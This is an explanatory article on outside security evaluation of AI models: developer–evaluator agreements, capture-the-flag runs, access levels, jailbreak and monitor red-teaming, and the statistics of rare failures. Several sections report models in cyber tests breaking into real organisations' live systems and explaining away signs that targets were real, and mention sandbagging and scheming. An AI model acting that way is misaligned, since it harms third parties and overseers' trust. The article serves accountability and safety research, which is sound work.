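# Outside security evaluation of AI systems and the division of responsibility between developers and evaluators

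## What is an outside security evaluation of an AI system?

An outside security evaluation of an AI system is a test of the system, or of the protections and computers around it, by outside evaluators, who do not work for the system's developer. The developer is the company that builds the model and decides whether to release it. Much of the evaluators' work concerns hacking, because a language model that can write software can also look for weaknesses in software and, given tools and enough time, exploit those weaknesses to break into computers. Developers test for this themselves, and they bring in outsiders partly to get test scenarios they could not build alone.

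### One engagement, from agreement to release

Before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it had Irregular, a commercial AI security firm, measure how well the model could attack computer systems. Both companies published the results, OpenAI in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Irregular in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Developers' accounts of similar tests describe the usual procedure.

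An engagement starts with the developer and the evaluator agreeing on the scope, meaning which systems and actions the test permits and which it forbids. They also need to agree on whether the model may use the internet, which safeguards to lower, how to handle passwords and keys, who monitors the runs, and what should stop a run. In an August 2026 post on outside testing, OpenAI (2026) said it would review its own practice on these points, which suggests that earlier agreements had left some of them loosely defined.

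The developer then gives the evaluator access to the unreleased model, sometimes in several versions. For biology tests of Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, a pre-release version, a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse, and two configurations with safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from being misused or doing harm. One common kind is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks harmful ones, such as a request for malware.

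The developer usually switches such safeguards off to test what the model can do, because a low score with a classifier running might only reflect the classifier's blocking. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it does this to measure the underlying model and considers it safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

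The evaluator then places the model in a test environment, which consists of the computers, network, tools and instructions for the exercise. A test environment meant to be sealed off from other systems and from the internet is called a sandbox. Irregular reported that it tested Astra in sandboxes without public internet access. Evaluators repeat each challenge because a model may fail several times before it passes, and each attempt is a run, so the number of runs grows quickly. Anthropic had 141,006 runs to examine when it reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. Each run produces a transcript, the full record of what the model was told, reasoned and did.

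Irregular scored Astra on three sets of challenges and compared it with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra also solved 20 of 22 shorter tasks at least once. Irregular had sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty and reported that Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the seven Elite. Astra's higher score on Hard than on Medium suggests that the difficulty labels are rough.

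The developer writes the results into a system card, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as a technical report on how an AI system is developed, evaluated and deployed. In Astra's card OpenAI set Irregular's scores beside its own tests and judged them all against its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

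- It can find previously unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical level. That conclusion cannot have been based on Irregular's tests alone, because Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see one in laboratory tests, where Astra broke the protections of a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. OpenAI also made the release decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

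*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the decision a test will inform and working back to the test. In its example, someone must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The threat is a software developer at a power plant or similar site, with no security training, who turns against the employer. This person already knows the site and can program, so those skills are not worth testing. The person lacks the ability to move from one machine to the next inside the network while running malicious code, so the evaluation should measure whether the AI system supplies that ability. The evaluation also needs a threshold, such as whether the person could do all this without standard security products detecting it. The paper recommends that experts agree on the threshold during the design, because a dispute about it after the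 results are in does far more damage.

### Inside a single run

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, a format that comes from public hacking competitions. The "flag" is a hidden piece of text, and a competitor proves success by submitting it. In the version Anthropic describes, the model receives a fictional scenario, for instance that it works for a made-up company and is attacking the company's internal systems. The model is told to break into another machine on the network and retrieve the flag stored there, but not what method to use.

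From there the model works on its own, issuing a command, reading the output and reasoning about it before issuing the next. It might scan the network for machines that respond, try weak passwords on one of them, find login details on a page left exposed by mistake, and use those to get further. The run succeeds if the model submits the right text, called the flag. This scoring can mislead because a model may reach the flag by a shortcut. In ExploitGym, a public benchmark that OpenAI used for Astra, a second AI system therefore checks that the model exploited the intended weakness.

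Runs vary widely in length. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since 2023 on 95 such challenges, in fields such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished one difficult reverse-engineering challenge in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, at a cost of $1.73. Anthropic examined seven capture-the-flag runs that each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

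Practice networks, also called cyber ranges, test a whole attack rather than a single break-in. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in the spring of 2026 GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts. The institute's ranges at that time had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that GPT-5.5 could do the same against a defended company.

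In a July 2026 test, for example, the UK AISI told the models to act as cybersecurity experts, compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. The institute switched off the cyber classifiers. It also left internet access open so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would, but it did not explicitly tell them which uses of that access were allowed.

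Test designers keep raising the difficulty because models keep passing. The first cyber evaluations were multiple-choice questions, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Capture-the-flag challenges followed, then tasks that isolate one skill, and then scenarios that require chaining many skills together. FrontierCyber goes further by testing models on current commercial and open-source products in which nobody has planted a weakness. A model that succeeds there may have found a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the product's makers. Astra found several, including one in a widely used open-source database that let it run its own code on the database server.

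### Safeguards, infrastructure and methods

All the tests described so far are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. Safeguard testing measures how well the protections hold. It is a form of red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Before Astra's release, four private organisations searched for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. OpenAI showed them which stage of its defences had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users cannot see. The organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Safeguards can also fail by blocking too much, so SecureBio tested harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Astra's protected version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

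Penetration testing instead targets the developer's own servers, accounts and software. It is much older than AI evaluation and has settled rules about whom a tester tells about a flaw and when, as Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, a former penetration tester, explained at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Companies also buy this kind of scrutiny through bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay anyone who reports a flaw. Google paid $12 million in one year to researchers who found problems in its software, according to Longpre in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*.

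Outsiders can also review how a developer does its own safety work. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" of how it evaluates and manages risks. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Outsiders can also investigate past incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an AI evaluation organisation, to investigate a set of incidents in its cyber tests. METR gets transcripts and may question employees, whom Anthropic allows to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

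### Who the evaluators are, and what "third party" means

Four kinds of outside evaluator were active in 2026. Commercial firms such as Irregular build and run tests for several developers. Another firm, Gray Swan, measured how often instructions hidden in web pages or files could make Astra act against its user. Non-profits include SecureBio and METR. UK AISI is the most prominent government institute, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports the institute's range results beside Anthropic's own evaluations. Bug-bounty researchers work as individuals and usually test products after release.

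People in the field classify evaluators by their relationship to the developer, though they do not all define the groups the same way. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, uses three classes. First-party testers are the developer's own staff. Second-party testers are outsiders the developer brings in, and Longpre includes UK AISI and OpenAI's network of red-teamers among them. Third-party testers are everyone else, including any user, journalist or researcher who finds a flaw and reports it.

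Developers use "third party" far more broadly. In August 2026, OpenAI used it for both UK AISI and Irregular. Anthropic calls Irregular one of its "third-party evaluation partners". At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI had already classed the company's partnerships with government safety institutes under "third party assessments". Readers who see the phrase in a system card therefore cannot tell from it who chose the tester, who paid, or whether there was a contract.

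Two plainer terms avoid the confusion. A contracted evaluator works under an agreement with the developer, paid or unpaid. An independent evaluator is one that the developer neither engages nor pays. Irregular's work on Astra was contracted, and so is METR's investigation, regardless of how much freedom METR has in carrying it out. Bounty hunters fit these terms less neatly because they choose their own targets without an invitation, but the developer pays for what they find and writes the programme's rules.

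### Four meanings of "vulnerability"

The word "vulnerability" is used just as loosely. In ordinary software security, it means a weakness that an attacker can exploit. In an AI evaluation, the weakness can be in any of four places, and each raises a different question about who is responsible.

A model flaw is a weakness in the model or its safeguards. Jailbreaks are the usual example. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI searched for jailbreaks, found new ones that got the model to help write exploits, and put mitigations in place. For model flaws, the question is which ones the developer must fix before release and which it may leave for later.

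A flaw in the developer's infrastructure lies in the software and machines around the model. Carlini gave the example of a weakness in the interface that other companies use to access a model. It affects the developer and every business that has built a product on that interface, and he found it unclear whom the discoverer should tell.

An environment flaw is a fault in the test set-up. In some evaluations that Irregular built for Anthropic, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Either company could have checked the connection before the runs began, which raises the question of whose duty it was to do so.

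The last possibility is a weakness in a system belonging to someone with no part in the test. If the model finds it in a copy of a product inside a sandbox, as Astra did with the database, the evaluator can report it privately to the maker. But Claude models got into the live systems of real organisations through the open connection in Irregular's environment, using weak passwords and other basic openings. When a model exploits a weakness on a live system, someone has to tell the owners, and someone may have to answer for the damage.

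One event can involve several of these weaknesses, and the parties may change their minds about which mattered most. In July 2026, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. By September, after a longer study of the transcripts, it had concluded that the models also behaved recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real. That conclusion shifts part of the responsibility to the developer, because an evaluator can answer for a connection it left open but doesn't control how the developer trained the model.

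## Why do developers hire outside evaluators when they have their own testers?

Developers still do most of the testing themselves, and outside evaluators add to it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and found that 68% were internal. There were few outside organisations, and the same ones ran evaluations for several developers.

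The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, describes three functions that the addition can serve:

- Confirmation: an outsider checks how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the results support its conclusions.
- Robustness: an outsider examines the developer's safety claims with different methods, which the outsider usually chooses.
- Supplementation: an outsider provides expertise or working time that the developer lacks, often by designing a test for the developer's internal use.

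The Forum bases this account on its own members' practice, so it is better evidence of what developers hope to gain than of whether they gain it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's external testing into three similar types. In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods to a risk area such as cybersecurity. In methodology reviews, they assess how OpenAI tests for a risk and interprets the results. In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their field and answer surveys about how it did. These types correspond roughly to the Forum's categories of robustness, confirmation and supplementation, except that OpenAI treats red teaming as a separate activity and the Forum counts it under robustness.

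### Specialist skill

The most obvious reason to hire outsiders is that they know things the developer's staff do not. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI needed to judge how much each system could help a motivated beginner do competent work in dangerous areas of biology. It invited a panel of specialists to try their own scenarios with a helpful-only model. They scored how much the guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and noted which steps the model explained in detail and which it only summarised. OpenAI included the results in its deployment assessments and reported them in both system cards.

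A fixed set of questions would have been a poor substitute for the panel, because a model can answer factual questions about a field without being able to help a beginner complete the work. The panel's scores are also limited, because they are experts' estimates of what a novice could do rather than results from novices who tried.

In cybersecurity, developers also need a steady supply of new test scenarios. Anthropic says that its partners offer an independent assessment and more varied environments and scenarios than it could build alone. The company's cyber testing began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and it has added more benchmarks as its models have improved. Anthropic does not compare its partners' scenarios with its own, but its claim is plausible because a firm such as Irregular builds tests for several developers and can spread the cost among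 them.

The Frontier Model Forum says that outside specialists save a developer from keeping a large permanent team for every kind of risk. It adds that a developer may have neither the data nor the expertise for highly specialised or classified subjects. A large developer could in principle hire more hackers and biologists, but filling these gaps by hiring is slow, and for classified material the developer would also need a government's permission.

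### Extra capacity before a launch

Outsiders can also add capacity when testing is intensive, such as in the weeks before a release. There is little evidence for this reason. The Forum mentions it without giving an example and also says that few organisations can do the work to the necessary standard. If those few serve most developers, two companies preparing launches in the same month will compete for the same evaluators.

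Developers mostly gain the time of people with rare skills from outside testing, but their own staff also have to put time into it. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI asked for regular technical discussions with the company's teams before and during a test, and for enough time to check its results and report them before deployment. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often do not get that time.

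### Different methods

One reason to hire outside evaluators is robustness, since a second team can check the developer's results with a different method. If the developer's own test misses a way of misusing the model, repeating the test won't reveal the gap, but the second team may notice it. If both teams reach the same answer by different methods, that answer deserves more confidence than either result alone.

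In one well-documented case, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Other assessments looked for deception and for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. METR used its time-horizon evaluation, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. SecureBio used its Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI gave the evaluators early versions of the model and some of its own results, and the cybersecurity and biology evaluators tested the model both with and without its safeguards.

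Several organisations could also read GPT-5's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI says this let the organisations look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly because it has detected a test. An evaluator who sees only a low score cannot tell sandbagging from inability, but the written reasoning sometimes shows which it was.

An assessment at Anthropic offers more direct evidence that outsiders notice things insiders miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 METR examined the company's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and identified several vulnerabilities that staff who worked with those systems had not found. One assessment cannot show how often this happens.

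Outside evaluators' different methods are not always better. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these methods vary in quality and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. Red teaming depends heavily on the testers' skill and imagination, and attackers may discover the most dangerous techniques only after release. Methods also go out of date. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated a model as a chatbot and prompted it as a user would. Such a test reveals little about a model that can work for hours with software tools.

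The Forum concedes that a developer's own staff can do open-ended testing if they have the right expertise and are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original assessment. This weakens the case for hiring outsiders, because a developer that only wanted fresh methods could set up a second internal team. But that team would still work for the company whose claims it was checking, which matters more when the task is to judge the company's reasoning or convince the public.

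### A check on the developer's reasoning

Someone has to reason from test scores to a conclusion about whether a model is safe to release, and that reasoning can be wrong even if every score is right. An outside evaluator can check both the scores and the reasoning by rerunning a test, reviewing its design, or examining every step from the evidence to the decision.

OpenAI chose a design review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and train it further. The usual safeguards therefore offered limited protection, because an attacker could remove them with further training. OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could raise the model's capability in biology or cybersecurity to "High", the level below Critical in its Preparedness Framework. It therefore trained the model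 itself to be as dangerous as possible in those areas and measured the result.

Repeating this work would have required computing infrastructure and technical expertise that few organisations outside the major developers have. An evaluator with less of both would probably have produced a weaker attack, and a reassuring result from a weak attack would have meant little. OpenAI instead asked outside assessors to review its methods and findings. Over several weeks it shared records of the evaluations and details of the training, and the assessors recommended improvements. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

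A review of this kind can reveal that a test measures the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a capture-the-flag exercise that might measure skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks. Reviewers have to rerun a test to find errors that appear only when it runs. Rerunning it can also show that scores change when someone rewords a prompt slightly. Because full repetition takes a lot of resources, the Forum says assessors more commonly concentrate on surprising or safety-critical results and on scores close to a threshold. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous level, a small error in the test could change the decision.

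A newer request is for outsiders to review a developer's whole safety argument. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said it wanted outsiders to assess its "safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it must state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk. OpenAI wants assessors to examine whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions in the argument, and whether the company's training methods reward deception or the evasion of restrictions.

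The Forum lists several mistakes that reviewers look for in such arguments. A company may treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, select the results that suit it, or assume that attackers will not think of simple techniques. A document review can also miss problems, because safeguards may work differently in practice from how the documents describe them.

An outside check matters most when a finding of low risk would let a developer launch a model with less protection. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, identifies this conflict of interest as a key difficulty when companies assess their own models. It also lists the information and skill that evaluations require, though a developer usually has plenty of both. Developers do not always judge in their own favour. *Path to Astra* explains that the model's Critical rating obliged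 OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

### Credibility with customers and governments

However good a developer's internal tests are, customers and governments have only the developer's word for the results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in November 2026 that outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable", NPR reported. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says one way outsiders can help is to turn private evidence into conclusions that the developer can share. The reviewer sees material the public cannot and publishes a judgement on it.

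METR investigated OpenAI's models after they broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, in the summer of 2026. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, trying to form their own understanding of how the models had behaved. The published account states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have more reason to believe this from METR than from OpenAI.

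OpenAI says it hopes outside testing will foster trust, and the Forum says that repeating tests can build confidence among stakeholders, but neither measures how much trust customers or governments gain. The companies seem to care about appearing open to scrutiny. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that when Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Legal requirements, and the prospect of more, add to the pressure for outside testing.

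An outside evaluation can also give a developer credibility it has not earned. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most serious risks, or do more to protect AI companies than people. That danger is greater when the developer chooses and pays the evaluator.

### Does outside evaluation change what developers do?

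Developers who valued outside testing only for appearances could publish the results and change nothing. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for public evidence of what developers do with the findings. Their paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 1,120 distinct findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations released between March 2023 and August 2026.

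Most of the findings did not call for a response from anyone in particular. The researchers classed 211 as adverse empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer which might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own published frameworks. They then searched for documented responses from companies and policymakers. A company's response counted only if it met all of these conditions:

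- The company had made a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access.
- The change was proportionate to the risk.
- The company had documented the change publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no such response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

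Developers may have acted on some of the 154 warnings behind the 86% figure, because a developer that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies sometimes have good reason to be quiet, since a detailed account of a repaired safeguard can help the next attacker. But developers also benefit from showing that they act on criticism, so discretion is unlikely to explain all the missing responses. The Belfer Center concludes only that there is little public evidence of developers responding consistently.

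The sample also combines evaluators with very different relationships to developers. An academic who publishes a finding about a released model may never have spoken to the developer. A contracted evaluator can report a problem privately while the developer can still change the model, and the published report may then not mention it. The study is therefore better evidence about findings that reach the public than about private work before a launch.

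Individual cases show that outside work can lead to changes. OpenAI altered its training procedure for gpt-oss after the methodology review. After three weeks of deep access, Rein and Kaufman found gaps in the company's monitoring (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI already had changes in progress and has since widened its coverage (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). Both examples come from organisations with an interest in showing that the arrangement works, so they are weak evidence of how often it does. The Belfer Center compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying fixes and following up could make developers' responses more consistent.

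### What in-house testing does better

The developer's own testers have several advantages that no outside contract fully reproduces, the largest of which is access. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes running standard tests and also monitoring models during training and during use inside the company. An evaluator who receives a nearly finished model shortly before launch can't do that monitoring, which matters because a model can cause harm before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

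In-house teams can also act quickly. When Anthropic began reviewing its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, it found worrying transcripts and stopped all such evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents in which its models had reached real organisations' systems. It did not have to negotiate for the records or persuade anyone else to halt the tests. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed them until the review.

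Secrecy is a further reason to keep testing in-house. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a tension between developers' wish to protect proprietary models and evaluators' need for access to a system and information about it. Some of this secrecy is commercial, but some serves safety, because every additional organisation that can use a helpful-only model is another place it could be stolen from. Evaluators need secrecy too, since a test loses much of its value if the developer can train a model on the questions.

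The developer's staff also know the model better. To measure a dangerous capability, a tester has to get the model's best performance, which may depend on the wording of the instructions or the tools the model has. A tester who does this badly will underestimate the model's capability. So UK AISI, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, asked developers to share the techniques that worked best and internal results it could use to calibrate its own.

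Internal and outside testing complement each other because they tend to miss different problems. With Astra, Irregular's tests alone would have understated the danger, because only OpenAI's own experts saw the model defeat a fully hardened target. At Anthropic, outside evaluators from METR found weaknesses that the staff had missed. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it.

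How to divide the work is less settled. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* suggests that the company should supply most of the facts and outsiders only a small share. On this view, analysing evidence requires different skills from producing it, and the people who test a company's computer security need not belong to the organisation that judges the overall risk. This arrangement makes good use of the developer's access, but the analysts would depend on facts that the developer may have got wrong or left out, so they would still need some outside tests to check those facts.

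Embedded assessment is meant to reduce that dependence by bringing outsiders into the developer's offices and giving them access to its systems, staff and documents. In OpenAI's programme, four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) will evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme did not give them the employee-level access Altman had promised.

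## How much can an outside evaluator see, and what can its tests rule out?

The conclusions an outside evaluator can draw depend on how much the developer lets it examine. Evaluators and developers have lacked a common way to describe that access, so in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed one. They separate three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3.

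### The three access levels

The levels build on an older distinction between black-box and white-box access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought, but cannot inspect its internals. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect them, including the activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. Grey-box access lies between the two.

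- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can also query helpful-only versions and snapshots from earlier in training, and can switch classifiers on and off. The developer shares the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message), a description of the safeguards, and general statements about its own test results.
- AL2 adds grey-box access and more information. The evaluator can train the model further on its own data and can see the probability that the model gave to each piece of its output. The developer describes in detail how it ran its own tests.
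- AL3 adds white-box access and comprehensive information. The evaluator can read and alter the model's internal states, and receives the developer's full test reports, its transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

An evaluator with AL1 access can find obvious weaknesses and show that a dangerous ability exists. Showing that an ability is absent is much harder at this level, because the result depends on how well the evaluator prompts the model. AL2 allows further training, which can bring out abilities that prompting leaves hidden, so a low score after such training is stronger evidence that the ability is absent. AL3 helps with problems that an evaluator would rarely find by trying prompts, such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only when a particular input appears.

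Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. Developers mostly grant access at the lower end of this range. Charnock and colleagues found no case of white-box access to a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) and no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

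Even AL1, the lowest level, calls for at least 20 business days, a figure taken from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so the Sonnet evaluations were too short to meet it. Developers have sometimes been more generous in other respects. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with details of how the safeguards worked and where they were known to fail. The survey relied on public information, so it may have missed private arrangements, and it predates the embedded assessments that began in autumn 2026.

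### What a few days allow

Commercial testing can be faster still. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the firm's typical turnaround as about 48 to 72 hours. In that time, the firm runs at least thousands of simulations, split across the model due for release, a baseline model and often others.

Three days is less than a sixth of the 20 business days in the Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Irregular can avoid part of this problem by building its scenarios in advance. But if a new model behaves oddly on the first day, the firm has little time to design a test to explain it.

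A developer can make up for some of the lost time by giving the evaluator deeper access. An evaluator who can see the probability of each possible answer needs fewer runs than one who has to estimate it by counting answers. Extra documents help less, since the evaluator won't have time to read them.

Evaluators can also run out of hard enough tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on its capabilities without developing harder tasks. METR still judged that the model was probably an advance in line with earlier trends, partly because of a small amount of extra evidence that Anthropic chose to share.

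### The security cost of access

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use this as an example of accidental exposure in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank.

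Stolen credentials are another danger. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records, and used them to copy large volumes of data. Those companies had trusted a supplier with access, much as a developer does when it gives an evaluator a login to an unreleased model.

Evaluators can also learn trade secrets from ordinary test results. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model returns, which evaluators would get at AL2, can reveal details of the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

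RUSI's report rates these dangers in a matrix of eight kinds of access and eight kinds of risk. A "high" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. The table lists only the high ratings.

| What the evaluator can reach | Risks that Hurel and colleagues rate high |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Bypassing safeguards |
| Model internals, to read | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
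| Model internals, to change | Tampering with the model; bypassing safeguards; use of the model to do harm; access that outlasts the test |
| Settings, such as the system prompt | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the model's capabilities; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connected systems | Access that outlasts the test |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the test |

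Every kind of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only read a model's answers could collect enough of them to train an imitation, a risk rated medium in the matrix. Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on expert judgements from three workshops and further consultations, and they call them indicative. They also say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their real examples did not necessarily involve evaluators.

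The two papers differ over AL2. Charnock and colleagues think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and is clearly feasible for developers. But AL2 lets an evaluator train the model further, and RUSI's report puts that in its riskiest category, the ability to change a model's internals. Much of the disagreement disappears if the evaluator trains a separate copy on the developer's servers, because the weights never leave the company and any tampering affects a copy that nobody will release. The evaluator could still learn how to defeat the safeguards, and that knowledge could leak.

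RUSI's report proposes technical, procedural and contractual measures against each risk:

- To prevent theft, a developer can keep the weights in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment, and block exports from it. The parties can also log each session and agree that the evaluator will destroy its data afterwards.
- To protect credentials, a developer can require hardware security keys and grant only the access that the test needs. It can also assess the evaluator's own security beforehand.
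- To stop access from outlasting the test, a developer can issue logins that expire automatically, and both sides can go through a checklist when the work ends.
- If an evaluator discovers a dangerous capability, the contract can require it to tell the developer within a set number of hours. The contract can also protect good-faith research from liability.

The report makes developers responsible for all the technical measures, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for all the contractual ones. It makes evaluators solely responsible for no measure, which seems too lenient because an evaluator controls its own staff and computers, where transcripts and passwords may be stored. Google, which is a developer, supported the project.

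### What a clean set of runs can rule out

Suppose that a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 runs on average, and an evaluator runs it 3,000 times. The chance that any one run goes by without the failure is 0.9999. The chance that all 3,000 do is

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

so the evaluator will miss the failure about 74% of the time.

The evaluator does not know the true failure rate and has to work out from the results which rates are plausible. If the rate is p, the chance of 3,000 runs without a failure is (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. Zero failures in 3,000 runs therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one in 1,000. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit. For a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure at least once, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs.

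Failures this rare still matter once a model is in wide use, because a rate of one in 10,000 means about 100 failures in a million uses. They also occur in practice. Irregular says that the incidents in which models went beyond its test environment happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the firm split 3,000 runs equally between a new model and a baseline, the new model would get 1,500, and the chance of missing a one-in-10,000 failure in it would rise to 86%.

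The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to fail, which may not be true of repeated runs of one scenario. If the 3,000 runs consisted of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and failure depended entirely on the scenario, the evaluator would have only 30 independent observations. A clean result would then rule out only failures that arise in more than about 10% of scenarios. Irregular traced its own problem to a single scenario, in which a supposedly fictional company name matched a real web domain, so more runs of the other scenarios would not have revealed it.

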